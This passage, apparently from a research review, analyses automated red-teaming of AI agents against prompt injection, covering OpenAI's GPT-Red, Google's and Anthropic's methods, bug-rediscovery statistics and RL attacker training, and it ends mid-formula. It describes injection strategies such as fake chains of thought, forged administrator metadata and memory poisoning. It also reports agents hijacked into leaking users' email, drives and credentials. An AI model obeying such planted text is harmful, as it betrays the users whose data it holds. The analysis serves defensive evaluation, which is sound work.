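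Wallace and colleagues tested how much this feedback helps an attacker. They gave the same attacking model an equal number of queries to a defender in two conditions. In one it made independent attempts, and in the other it revised its attack after each response. The model succeeded in more scenarios when it revised, and the advantage grew with the number of queries. Someone who plants text on a web page and never sees the response can only make independent attempts, so the lab attacker has more queries and also benefits more from each one.

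Outsiders who rehearse attacks on their own accounts can't see the hidden reasoning that the Atlas attacker could read. They see only a refusal or an unhelpful answer, and have to guess why the attack failed.

OpenAI's threat model gives GPT-Red more information than a typical outsider has, but less freedom. GPT-Red knows what the user has asked for, which outsiders often don't. But the rules limit how much it can edit and usually fix the position of the attack in advance, while outsiders can choose which page or inbox to target, plant text in several places and come back the next day with a follow-up.

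### GPT-Red against human red-teamers

In its announcement of GPT-Red, OpenAI reports that the attacker succeeded in 84% of scenarios against GPT-5.1, compared with 13% for human red-teamers. The scenarios came from OpenAI's replica of the public competition that CAISI described. GPT-Red had not trained on these scenarios or goals, so its skill carried over to new settings.

The human figure of 13% is harder to interpret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the original competition, participants got at least one attack through in 35% of scenarios even against the most resistant of the 13 models. So the 13% can't be the share of scenarios in which someone eventually attacked GPT-5.1 successfully, unless the replica used a different set of scenarios.

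OpenAI's technical paper suggests another explanation. Wallace and colleagues call the measure an average success rate, and say that each scenario came with a human-written attack, which they removed so that a model could write a new one. The 13% may therefore be how often the human attacks worked when OpenAI replayed them. If so, people may have written some of those attacks for other models, whereas GPT-Red revised its own against GPT-5.1 itself. Dziemian and colleagues found that an attack doesn't always work a second time, even on the same model, so replaying would also lose some successes by chance.

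GPT-Red's lead over the humans comes partly from querying the target and partly from its training. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, did about as well as the humans when it wrote a single attack without querying the target. It did much better with the query tool, and GPT-Red did better still.

The people in the competition also had useful access. They could read the whole conversation leading up to the injection, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could try an attack repeatedly before submitting it for judging. But GPT-5.1 joined the contest late and received the fewest attempts of any model. The organisers switched off its reasoning, and in most scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply also gave no sign of it. If OpenAI changed either condition in its replica, the success rates would differ for reasons unrelated to who wrote the attacks.

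GPT-5.1 was also a fairly easy target by the time of the test. OpenAI had trained it to resist injection, but not on attacks from a strong automated attacker. In the same setting, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

GPT-Red might well beat people who had the same number of queries and the same feedback, but such a test would only measure success in scenarios that someone else had chosen. In a footnote, Wallace and colleagues say that their result doesn't make GPT-Red universally better than humans, who may find new scenarios or classes of attack that it doesn't try. For example, a person attacking a product might start with a feature that nobody at OpenAI had thought to include in training.

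GPT-Red and people outside OpenAI found at least one strategy in common, the fake chain of thought. OpenAI credits an early version of GPT-Red with discovering it, and it succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-5.1 in direct-injection tests. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the competition's attacks into 27 strategies, and this one had the highest success rate, at 4.3% across all models. The two rates aren't comparable, because OpenAI's attacker specialised in the strategy and the competition involved indirect injection.

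OpenAI regards its discovery as independent. But its staff contributed to the competition paper, and the organisers gave each laboratory the attacks on its own models, so the published accounts don't show who found the strategy first. If the discoveries were independent, they are slight evidence that a laboratory's automated attacker can find the same strategies as outsiders.

### A vending machine and ten thefts

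GPT-Red also attacked a working product. Vendy, an agent from Andon Labs, runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. It talks to customers on Slack, tracks stock, sets prices and orders goods. Wallace and colleagues gave GPT-Red a description of the system, a simulation to practise on and three goals. The goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to $0.50, to get Vendy to order something worth more than $100 and sell it for $0.50, and to cancel another customer's order.

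GPT-Red achieved all three on the real machine by inventing metadata which suggested that its message came from a trusted administrator. This is better evidence about real attacks than results from the competition replica, because GPT-Red had incomplete knowledge of Vendy's underlying model and software. But unlike an ordinary customer, GPT-Red could practise on a simulation that closely mirrored the real system and watch the simulated agent's tool calls.

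The test also did not compare the automated attacker with human attackers. Posing as someone in authority was among the most common strategies in the public competition, so a persistent customer might have managed the same attack without any training run. A successful attack would have been worth perhaps $100 in stolen goods, which is little for a professional criminal but might tempt a bored office worker.

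The researchers made a cleaner comparison by running GPT-Red and an ordinary GPT-5.5 three times each on ten data-theft tasks. The target was Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent, running on a small model called GPT-5.4 mini. Both attackers had the same tools, could choose which task to attack next and could use what they learned on one task in another. They made similar progress on the easy tasks, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red went on to solve harder ones.

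Both attackers had the same access, so GPT-Red's training probably explains its lead. The size of that lead is uncertain because the comparison used only ten tasks and one fairly weak target. The easy tasks may matter more for outside attackers. On those tasks, GPT-Red's expensive training gave it little advantage over a general-purpose model of a kind that outsiders can rent, so an outsider who needs only one easy weakness may not need anything like GPT-Red. The public version of the general-purpose model might refuse to write attacks, however.

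### Google and Anthropic

*Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (Gavish, 2026) describes a different process, which Google uses to protect its AI model, Gemini, in products such as Gmail and Docs. An automated system generates attacks and revises them. Google adds the attacks this system finds to a central catalogue, along with attacks from its own human testers, outside researchers who report weaknesses for a reward, and public disclosures. A tool called Simula then generates variants of the catalogued attacks, and Google uses these variants to train and test its defences.

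GPT-Red has to find a working strategy itself, while Simula starts with known attacks. Google's approach therefore brings ideas from outside attackers directly into its training data. It is unclear from the account whether the variants go much beyond new wordings. If they don't, the defences might still fail against a strategy that isn't in the catalogue.

Google tests each new defence by running simulated attacks on its products with the defence on and then off. This is a sensible way to isolate the defence's effect, but Gavish doesn't publish the success rates, and says only that training Gemini to ignore injected instructions has reduced successful attacks without making the model less efficient. Gavish also reports a 75% boost in generating synthetic data, but that measures how productive the process is, not how well Gemini resists attack.

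Wallace and colleagues cite Google's 2025 paper on defending Gemini among earlier projects that either prompted an existing model to write attacks or trained an attacker on narrow goals in a few settings. By this account, GPT-Red differs from earlier trained attackers mainly in the scale of its training and the range of tasks it covers. Two GPT-Red researchers, Christopher Choquette-Choo and Milad Nasr, also co-wrote the Gemini paper.

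Anthropic has used Shade, a trained attacker from Gray Swan, the security company that also ran the public competition. Dziemian and colleagues cite the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the safety report published with that model in 2025, as an example of testing with Shade. An outside supplier's attacker might use strategies that a developer's own attacker would miss. But testing makes a model more robust only if the developer uses the results to improve it.

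### Costs that remain unpublished

OpenAI hasn't said what GPT-Red cost in dollars or how many GPU-hours it used. It describes the scale only by comparison with the post-training of its GPT-5 models, and it gives no figure for that post-training either. Google's write-up on Workspace doesn't give a cost for its automated attacker.

Without these figures, nobody outside the companies can work out what each successful attack costs a laboratory. Training is a fixed cost, which OpenAI can spread over every attack that GPT-Red finds and every later model that trains on them. If, for illustration, training cost $10 million and GPT-Red found a million working attacks, the fixed cost would be $10 per attack. If those attacks used only 50 distinct strategies, it would be $200,000 per strategy. The cost per strategy is more useful for judging whether the laboratory is staying ahead of outsiders, but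 OpenAI hasn't published the count of strategies needed to calculate it.

Outsiders would pay a similar fixed cost to build an equivalent attacker. OpenAI uses GPT-Red only internally and keeps it separate from the models it deploys, so that outsiders can't benefit from the training without paying for their own. Anyone who stole a copy would avoid the training cost and pay only to run it and query the target.

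## Whether resisting a strong attacker implies resisting weaker ones

In OpenAI's replica of the public competition, fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's attempts succeeded against GPT-5.6, the model that OpenAI had trained on GPT-Red's attacks. It is tempting to conclude that attackers with far less computing power will do even worse. That conclusion needs four premises:

1. The lab attacker could in principle produce any attack that an outsider could.
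2. Its search reaches the attacks that outsiders will use.
3. Training on what it finds removes the weakness and not only the example.
4. The deployed system and its surroundings match what the laboratory tested.

GPT-Red's strength doesn't guarantee any of them, because a strong attacker can still miss a weakness that a weaker one finds.

Even if each premise is mostly true, the defence can also miss many attacks. Suppose the lab attacker could produce 95% of outsiders' attacks, its search finds 80% of those, training fixes the weaknesses behind 80% of the attacks it finds, and 90% of those fixes still work in the deployed product. These invented figures multiply to about 55%, so the defence would miss nearly half of outsiders' attacks.

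The true share could be higher, because training may also protect against attacks the laboratory never found. Training that generalises well can make up for a limited search.

### What the lab attacker could produce

In plain text, such as an email, GPT-Red could in principle write anything an outsider could, because a language model can output any sequence of tokens. A program that picks tokens at random could do the same, so this ability means little unless the attacker's search is likely to find the attacks that matter.

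The premise is false for attacks that the training rules exclude, such as one spread over two emails and a calendar entry, each harmless by itself. Wallace and colleagues also exclude some attacks as unrealistic. In jailbreak training, for example, the checks reject anything that doesn't resemble a plausible conversation, even though apparent gibberish can sometimes work as a jailbreak.

Attackers usually find such strings with a numerical search that changes the text a little at a time. Wallace and colleagues regard these methods as complementary to their own. They point out that the methods often need access to the model's internals, take a great many queries and carry over poorly to new models. An outsider attacking a commercial product would have trouble with all three, so this omission may do OpenAI little harm.

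A developer can also change the rules to include a missing kind of attack once someone has thought of it, as OpenAI did when it made self-replication one of GPT-Red's goals. Kinds of attack that nobody at the laboratory has thought of remain a problem.

### A part-time attacker against ten million hours of testing

*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) makes the best-known argument that a huge search can miss what a tiny one finds. In its example, Paddy wants to steal a list of informers from a British Army computer, and Brian works for the army to stop him. The computer runs a large program with a million bugs, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find, on average. Paddy can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which together give him the equivalent of 10 million hours of testing a year.

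With a million such bugs, testers find one every 1,000 hours on average. Paddy therefore finds about one a year and Brian about 10,000. The chance that Brian has found one particular bug after $T$ hours of testing is

$$1-e^{-T/1{,}000{,}000{,}000}.$$

After 10 million hours of testing, 10,000 times as much as Paddy has done, there is only about a 1% chance that Brian knows about Paddy's bug.

Anderson's paper gives different results: 100,000 bugs for Brian and a 10% chance that Paddy's is among them. Those figures would require about 100 million hours of testing a year, so the paper contains a tenfold error. The results that follow from its stated inputs support Anderson's case more strongly than the results it reports.

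After ten years, the chance that Brian has found Paddy's first bug is 9.5% if he tests for 10 million hours a year and 63% if he tests for 100 million, so Anderson's statement that Brian will have found it by then is also too strong. By that time Paddy has about ten bugs and needs only one that Brian has missed. The chance that Brian has found all ten is about 1% at the faster pace and practically zero at the slower one. To have a 99% chance of finding the first bug, Brian would need 4.6 billion hours of testing, which would take 460 years at 10 million hours a year.

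Brian does badly because there are so many bugs, not because Paddy is clever. In the next table, the pace stays at one find per 1,000 hours and only the number of bugs changes.

| Bugs in the program | Chance that Brian knows Paddy's bug after one year |
|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 99.995% |

With 1,000 bugs, most of Brian's 10,000 finds are repeats and he misses almost nothing. A laboratory searching for injections could be at either end of this table, depending on what counts as a bug. If every wording is a separate bug, the number is practically unlimited and no laboratory will find more than a tiny fraction of them. There are far fewer strategies than wordings. Dziemian and colleagues needed only 27 strategies to sort the attacks from the public competition, although such a list can't include strategies that nobody has used yet.

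Anderson considers three things that might help the defender. First, perhaps only 1% of the bugs matter for security. This wouldn't help, because Paddy could recruit 100 volunteers to cover the 100,000 hours he would then need to find a useful bug, and Brian's chance of knowing that bug would still be 1%. Second, a single repair might remove many bugs at once, as a new compiler (the tool that turns source code into a running program) could do for a common type of memory error. Third, the designers could make the security-critical part of the system small enough to test completely. For an agent, that could mean limiting which tools can send data or money out, so that most hijackings achieve nothing.

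The example also assumes that every bug is equally hard to find, which favours Paddy. If 1,000 of the million bugs were easy to find and accounted for half of all finds, Brian would find more than 99% of the easy ones in a year. Paddy's bug would have an even chance of being easy, so the chance that Brian knew about it would rise from 1% to about 50%.

If the army then fixes the easy bugs, Paddy needs twice as long to find anything, but whatever he does find is almost certainly unknown to Brian. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea*, an early response to Anderson's argument, describes a similar result from related work, that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the obvious bugs are gone. A big search by a laboratory can therefore make attacks harder for outsiders to find without coming close to finding every attack itself.

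### How often two searchers find the same flaw

Anderson invented his figures, but researchers have measured the rate of rediscovery in real software, meaning how often two parties independently find the same flaw. Ablon, in *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, presented research by the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, on 207 exploits (code that takes advantage of a flaw) that a private group had held between 2002 and 2016. A zero-day flaw is one that the software's maker doesn't yet know about.

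RAND divided the years into equal periods and measured the share of the group's secret flaws that someone else had found and made public by the end of each period. The median was 0.87% for 90-day periods and 5.7% for one-year periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%. The flaws had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public.

So in a typical year, software companies, bug hunters and everyone else who publishes flaws found about one in 18 (roughly 6%) of those this group held. That is between the 1% implied by Anderson's inputs and the 10% stated in his paper. The match is partly luck, but it suggests that, for large software, Anderson is realistic to describe a well-resourced defender as missing most of the flaws an attacker knows.

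Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that the study measured how often flaws became public, whereas critics of government secrecy want to know how often a hostile agency finds them. This matters less when judging a laboratory's search, where the question is whether defenders find what an attacker already has. Ablon suggests the rate may be low because flaws are so dense that removing one hardly helps, or because they are so hard to find that few other people will come across them. The second would be better for a developer, because fewer outsiders would then have an attack to use.

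*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found more overlap among over 2,600 flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity. It counted a rediscovery when two parties reported the same flaw.

| Software | Share of flaws that more than one party reported |
|---|---|
| OpenSSL, an encryption library | about 3.5% (2 of 57) |
| Chrome | 10.8% (195 of 1,798) |
| Firefox | 14% |
| Android | 21.9% (77 of 352) |
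| All four | 12.7% |

These rates probably understate the overlap, because Herr and colleagues could count a second report only if it arrived before the flaw became public, and people have little reason to report a flaw after that. They attribute much of the difference from RAND's figure to data and method. The private group may also have held on to flaws that were unusually hard to find, while the people reporting to Chrome and Android were often using similar tools. Herr and colleagues deliberately count duplicates found with similar tools, including those where an outsider and Google's own automated tester found the same flaw.

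Some flaws also seem to become easier to find at a particular moment. Heartbleed, a serious flaw in OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years, and then a Google researcher and a Finnish security company found it within days of each other. That would be very unlikely if testers searched at random. New tools, new ideas or a shift in attention can lead several people to the same flaw at once.

Even at Android's rate, nearly four in five flaws have only one known finder. More recent figures suggest that software still has plenty of flaws left to find. Lbath, Suri and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, counted 89,749 public vulnerability records in the first ten months of 2026, up from 39,638 in the same months of 2025. From July to October, severe flaws at least ten years old appeared 6 to 11 times as often per month as in 2025, so years of testing by people and conventional tools had evidently missed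 many of them. Lbath and colleagues can't determine how much of the increase is due to AI, but they see no sign so far that the flaws are running out.

### Searchers built on similar models

Anderson's argument depends on different testers finding different bugs. That was a safe assumption in 2001, but an outsider may now search with a model much like the laboratory's own. If similar models find similar bugs, the laboratory has a better chance of finding them first.

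Maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system, have seen something like this. Willison (2026) quotes the developer Willy Tarreau, who says that reports to the kernel's security list rose from two or three a week to between five and ten a day. Tarreau also says that people using slightly different tools were now reporting the same bug on a daily basis, which had never happened before. Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, blamed "different people finding the same things with the same tools", according to TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'*. According to new Linux documentation quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, when a bug is found with AI, several researchers often find it on the same day.

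The maintainers now treat such bugs as already public. Valsorda (2026) explains in *Vulnerability Reports Are Not Special Anymore* that attackers can ask their own model to find a flaw instead of waiting for it to be published. In October 2026, according to Lbath and colleagues, three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language for websites, within six weeks. Attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date.

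Duplicates can also increase just because there are more reports, even if the searchers are no more alike. A list that receives 20 times as many reports has about 400 times as many pairs that could match. Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, avoid this problem by comparing AI searchers with each other and with people. They collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months, then had AI agents search the code from the start of that period. The bugs were of all kinds, not only security flaws.

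The bugs found by repeated runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped much more with each other than with the maintainers' bugs. For the median type of bug, the overlap between runs was 6.3 times the overlap with the maintainers' bugs. Different models also tended to find and miss the same bugs. When all nine Luna runs had found one of the maintainers' bugs, another model found it 87% of the time, compared with 5% when no Luna run had found it.

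*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* also suggests that different agents tend to miss the same vulnerabilities. In that 2026 study, the three leading agents together found about nine in ten of the vulnerabilities that programmers had introduced. All eight agents together found only one more vulnerability than the best four. No agent found the remaining 23, far more than would be expected if the agents' errors were independent.

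Other results seem to contradict this. *AI vulnerability models find almost no common flaws* (Mitchell, 2026) reports a test by the company Echo in which three models from different developers searched the same code. Of 121 potential issues, one was found by all three models, 20 by two models, and 100 by only one. Even the same model's findings can vary between runs. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) repeated each scan five times. Of the 161 findings that a conventional scanner had not reported, 80 appeared in only one run, whereas 134 of the 158 findings that the scanner had also reported appeared in all five.

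Paina and colleagues offer a way to reconcile these results. They describe a stable core of bugs that a model finds nearly every time, plus an endless supply of others that it finds only rarely. Two similar searchers will both find the core, but each will also find a few different rare ones. On average, only 57% of the findings from one Luna run also appeared in another.

A laboratory can deal with the core by running its attacker many times. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover flaws that AI had already found, suggests that using different models also helps. Four scans by one model found roughly 12 to 20 more flaws than one scan, and spreading the scans over several models found still more, because the flaws each model missed only partly overlapped. GPT-Red is a single model, so training it with many defenders varied its targets but not the model doing the searching.

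If injections behave like software bugs, the laboratory would be best protected against an outsider who spends an afternoon with a similar model, since most of what that person finds will come from the core. It would be less well protected against people who look for attacks themselves, because the best configuration in PROBE found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed. Five runs of another model, Muse Spark 1.3, found 26.7% in total, while a single run averaged 15.9%. Finding the maintainers' bugs more often required a particular environment or a person looking at the output, whereas the agents mostly read the code.

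Having more outsiders also makes it more likely that at least one of them finds a weakness the laboratory missed. Suppose a laboratory has found 90% of the weaknesses that outsiders come across. If ten outsiders each have a different weakness, the chance that the laboratory has found all ten is only 35%. If they all used the same model and found the same weakness, the chance would be 90%. As a group, outsiders are therefore less likely to find something the laboratory missed when they rely on the same few models.

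There is little direct evidence of overlap for injections. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that Ye and colleagues had also discovered the fake chain of thought, but one shared strategy isn't enough to estimate a rate. Injections also differ from software bugs in ways that could raise or lower the overlap. A bug sits at one place in the code, so it is clear whether two people have found the same one. Because two injections can share a strategy but differ in wording, target and success rate, researchers would have to decide how similar they must be to count as a match.

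### Removing the weakness or only the example

Finding an attack is useful only if the developer can remove what made it work. A software maker can usually find and change the faulty lines, but Lbath and colleagues cite research in which about 7% of 4,080 security fixes failed to remove the flaw completely.

A model has no faulty line of code to correct. It may learn to identify where text came from, or only what common attacks look like, a distinction Ye and colleagues draw. Learning where text came from would be like Anderson's new compiler, which removes a whole class of bugs with a single repair. The model could also learn to be wary only in situations that resemble its training tasks.

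Unlike an ordinary software fix, retraining adjusts the same parameters that hold everything else the model has learned, so later training on an unrelated skill might weaken the resistance again. A developer therefore has to keep testing for old weaknesses as well as new ones.

Resisting a strong attacker may imply resisting weaker ones because a lab attacker can produce thousands of variations on each weakness, and a model trained on that many may learn the general rule more easily than the exceptions.

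### Where deployed agents differ from the test

Even a complete fix protects users only in conditions like those of the test. OpenAI designed GPT-Red's threat model to be realistic, and GPT-Red's success against the vending machine suggests that some of what it learned carries over to real products. But deployed agents have features that the training procedure barely covers or leaves out.

| Feature | In GPT-Red's training | In a deployed product |
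|---|---|---|
| Persistent memory | The training system scores an attack in the run where the agent meets it | The agent may save text and act on it weeks later |
| Several steps | The attacker usually edits one tool response or a few files | An attack can unfold over several pages and linked accounts |
| Images | Included, but with less training than text | Any page, email or document can contain one |
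| Added tools | Attacks on agents arrive in untrusted outside content | Other installed software may be able to send commands |
| Permissions | Private data is simulated | The agent may have the user's real logins on many sites |

In 2026, researchers demonstrated weaknesses in deployed agents that correspond to most of these rows. Each result applies to the product as tested, and the vendor may have changed it since.

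**Persistent memory.** An attack called MEMGHOST uses one email to plant false memories in an agent. Antipov (2026), in *Один имейл — и ИИ-помощник уже врёт вам* ("One email, and the AI assistant is already lying to you"), reported in July that even a model trained to ignore outside instructions stored the false information in 49% of cases. The share of cases that end in harm could be lower, because the agent may not act on what it stored. But the result shows a gap in such training, because a planted fact contains no command to refuse, and by the time the agent uses it, it looks like any other information in the agent's memory.

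TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* reports the security firm Forcepoint's description of how hidden text on a web page could become a lasting "fact" that an agent trusts in unrelated tasks weeks later. The delay also makes the attack harder to trace. A test that ends with the first task would score the agent as safe. The developer could extend the test to later tasks, but would have to guess which ones the false memory might affect.

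The security company LayerX attacked six AI browsers in several steps. It first persuaded them that they were in a fictional world where the usual rules didn't apply, and they then treated stealing the user's credentials as the next level of a puzzle. The six included OpenAI's ChatGPT Atlas, Perplexity's Comet and Anthropic's Claude extension for Chrome. LayerX notified all the vendors, but The Next Web's *“BioShocking” tricks AI browsers into leaking your passwords* reported in July 2026 that the attack still worked on most of them.

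A game that unfolds level by level is a poor match for training in which the attacker edits one tool response, although a short version might fit into one response. The same idea worked on products from several companies, which is some evidence that developers' searches were missing a strategy that outsiders could find. How much this evidence counts against GPT-Red depends on whether Atlas was then running a model trained on GPT-Red's attacks.

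The security firm Zenity showed that one injection can compromise several of a user's accounts. In August 2026, Notebookcheck reported that a single prepared email could hijack Claude in Chrome when the user asked for a summary of the inbox. The agent leaked the contents of the user's Gmail and shared their whole Google Drive with the attacker, who also gained control of their Slack, X and Claude accounts. CTech reported that, with Comet, a calendar invitation led to stolen credentials and a compromised password manager account.

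The entry point in the Claude demonstration was one email, which is well within GPT-Red's threat model. An agent that ignored the email would have prevented everything that followed. But a training scenario with one fixed goal, such as leaking a particular file, doesn't measure how many other accounts the same mistake would open. These attacks were on Anthropic's and Perplexity's products, so they don't test OpenAI's training directly.

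**Images.** GPT-Red can attack through images with the help of an image generator. In some scenarios it alters a limited region of a web page, such as a banner advertisement, and in others it adds or replaces a picture in a search result. In one example it produced a realistic coffee receipt with a malicious web address printed on it. However, Wallace and colleagues say that GPT-Red has had less practice with images, so a low success rate for its image attacks could be due to a weak attacker as easily as a robust defender. Having image specialists attack deployed agents would help to distinguish these explanations.

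**Added tools.** In May 2026, CyberScoop's *Flaw in Claude’s Chrome extension* reported that any other browser extension could hijack Claude's. In July, the firm Manifold Security described a way to do this, which Constantin (2026) explains in *AI agent security*. Claude for Chrome starts certain built-in tasks when the user clicks, but it didn't check that the click was real. Another extension could fake the click and make Claude read the user's Gmail, Google Docs and Calendar. Manifold rated the flaw high severity, or critical if the user had let Claude act without asking, because Claude then read the data silently.

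If both reports are accurate, this kind of attack still worked in July, despite whatever Anthropic did after May. Adversarial training couldn't have prevented it, because the model receives what looks like an ordinary request from its user. Even a model that ignored every instruction in a web page would carry out that request. The remedy is ordinary code that checks where the click came from.

**Permissions.** Browsers' same-origin policy normally stops one website from reading another's data. An agent that can read and act on every open page may carry data from one site to another. Researchers at the University of Washington studied seven agentic browsers and found that four gave attackers ways round the policy. They successfully attacked ChatGPT Atlas, using one website to steal information from another embedded in it. They also found the conditions for similar attacks in Claude for Chrome,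 Comet and Chrome with Gemini.

A better-trained model would help by refusing to carry the information, but the browser's designers could also restore the rule for the agent, so that a hijacked model could access less. Training with simulated accounts can't show which of these boundaries the real product lacks.

All these demonstrations came from skilled people looking for failures to publish. They show that the attacks can work, but apart from the 49% for MEMGHOST, they don't show how often. They also provide no evidence that criminals have used the same methods.

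A deployed product can also be harder to attack than the version tested. Wallace and colleagues left out OpenAI's system-level protections when they ran GPT-Red in the competition replica, and they say this makes the success rates higher than real attackers would achieve. A product may filter what the agent reads, block suspicious actions or ask the user to approve them. These protections need testing too. Zenity's email attack on Claude worked even in the mode where the assistant is supposed to ask before it acts.

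## Overfitting to the attacks a laboratory generates

A model overfits when it does well on examples like those in its training data and badly on others. After adversarial training, an overfitted model would resist the lab attacker's injections but not an outsider's. The model can overfit to the training attacks' wording, their strategy, or the task and setting in which the agent encounters them, and an outsider's injection can differ in any of these.

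### Three kinds of overfitting

A model has overfitted to wording if it has only learned to detect particular phrases. It might ignore a planted note claiming that the user's task is complete, but act on the same claim in French. Researchers can test for this by rephrasing the training attacks, keeping everything else the same, and checking whether more of them succeed.

A model has overfitted to the strategies in its training data if it resists every phrasing of them but fails against a new strategy. To detect this, the developer has to keep all examples of at least one strategy out of training and then attack the model with it. Testers also need a way to decide which attacks share a strategy, which is partly a matter of judgement.

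Overfitting to a task or setting means that the model resists attacks only in familiar kinds of work. It may ignore commands in emails but follow them in a code repository, or refuse to send files to a stranger but accept a changed delivery address. Researchers can check for this by testing the model on domains, tools or attacker goals that were left out of training entirely. *AutoPI* cites an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, in which training the model to recognise injections in tool results left early versions more likely to follow instructions planted in text a user had pasted.

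Wallace and colleagues note that early adversarial training dealt with small image classifiers, which attackers could fool by slightly altering a picture. Training on altered pictures protected them mainly against the type of alteration used. A classifier trained against tiny changes to every pixel often remained vulnerable to large changes in a few pixels.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

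Mode collapse follows from the way many automated attackers learn. RL-Hammer and PISmith, two published attackers, write a group of candidate injections for each task. Each candidate earns a reward $r$ of 1 if it hijacks the target and 0 if it fails. The training procedure then works out how much better or worse each candidate did than its group:

$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is its standard deviation. If four of 16 candidates succeed, each success scores about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6. Training makes text like the successes more likely and text like the failures less likely.

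If all four successes used the same strategy, the attacker will use it more often next time. Strategies that failed become rarer, even if a better-written attempt would have worked. Once one strategy works reliably, the attacker gets no extra reward for finding another.

Developers have tried several remedies. OpenAI replaced a single defender with many, because the single defender had narrowed the attacker's strategies. RL-Hammer's developers added a reward for injections that differ from one another in wording or overall meaning, but the attacker learned to obtain it by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. PISmith receives a bonus for less predictable wording, and the bonus shrinks once its attacks succeed often enough. Neither reward measures whether the attacker has found a new strategy.

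### A stronger attacker and a weaker defender

*PIPETTE* (He et al., November 2026) tested whether a more successful attacker produces a better defence. It ran RL-Hammer and PISmith on 560 pairs of user tasks and malicious goals from AgentDyn, a benchmark that covers shopping, software projects and everyday errands. The target was Qwen3-4B, a small open model.

PISmith broke 68.75% of the pairs at least once, compared with 33.39% for RL-Hammer. It also produced more working injections (7,132 compared with 4,282) from half as many candidates.

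The researchers then trained copies of the model on each attacker's collection. They trained one copy by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for finishing the user's task without obeying the injection, and another by supervised fine-tuning on the actions the model took when there was no attack. They did the same with Llama-8B, a somewhat larger model on which the two attackers were nearly equal, at 27.32% for PISmith and 25.18% for RL-Hammer.

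They tested the four pairs of defenders on 40 task pairs from AgentDojo, using three attacks that were not used in training. ChatInject is a static attack that imitates the markers between speakers' turns. The other two, TAP and a genetic search, are iterative, with up to about 250 attempts per task pair. The worst-case success rate is the share of the 40 task pairs broken by the most successful of the three attacks.

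| Model and training method | Worst-case success, RL-Hammer data | Worst-case success, PISmith data | Clean tasks finished, RL-Hammer data | Clean tasks finished, PISmith data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% | 47.5% | 54.6% | 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 12.5% | 49.5% | 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% | 27.5% | 29.9% | 25.8% |
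| Llama-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 15.0% | 20.0% | 15.5% | 16.5% |

PISmith's attacks produced the weaker defender in three of the four settings. The largest gap was for Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning, with 19 hijacked tasks against 11 (Zorz, *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, 2026). The gap in the other settings was only one or two tasks, so the evidence that a stronger attacker can make a defence worse comes mostly from one comparison. Even that difference is not statistically significant at the usual 5% level if the results are treated as two independent samples of 40, though a task-by-task comparison might be more sensitive. It is safer to conclude that doubling the attacker's success rate did not clearly improve the defence.

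Qwen3-4B finished fewer clean tasks (tasks with no injection) after reinforcement learning on RL-Hammer's attacks than on PISmith's, so some of its extra resistance may have come from doing less. That can't explain the result for Llama-8B after reinforcement learning, where PISmith's attacks produced a defender that was both less useful and slightly easier to hijack than RL-Hammer's did. Llama-8B finished 40.2% of clean tasks before this training and only about 16% after supervised fine-tuning, so its low attack success rates in that setting are weak evidence that it learned to resist attacks.

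### Rewarding new strategies

He and colleagues suspected that PISmith owed its extra successes to using the same few strategies on more tasks. To check, they needed to measure strategies separately from wording. For each successful injection, they had a language model explain briefly how the text redirected the agent, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Another model turned each explanation into a vector, a list of numbers, so that similar explanations had similar vectors. A method called dictionary learning then looked for a small set of basic strategies, or primitives, that could be combined to reproduce all the explanations. It does this by solving

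$$\min_{D,\Gamma}\ \tfrac12\lVert X-D\Gamma\rVert_F^2+\alpha\lVert\Gamma\rVert_{1}.$$

The columns of $X$ are the explanations, and the columns of $D$ are the 32 primitives. $\Gamma$ contains the amount of each primitive in each explanation. The first term penalises inaccurate reproduction, the second penalises using many primitives at once, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between them. The method also limits the length of each primitive's vector.

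To score a new injection, the procedure finds the primitives that best match it and has a language model rate from 1 to 5 how fully they explain it. The procedure then rescales the rating to an explainability score $E$, which ranges from 0 for a strategy that is new to the collection to 1 for one that the collection already contains.

If an attacker keeps finding new strategies, its dictionary should get better at explaining attacks from elsewhere. He et al. rebuilt each attacker's dictionary every 25 training steps and scored it on ChatInject's attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off at about 0.20 on Qwen3-4B and 0.35 on Llama-8B. PISmith's score stopped rising or fell after the first two rounds, though the researchers think repeated strategies may have distorted the dictionary.

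Their remedy, PIPETTE, gives the attacker an additional reward of

$$r_{\text{cov}}=s\,(1-E),$$

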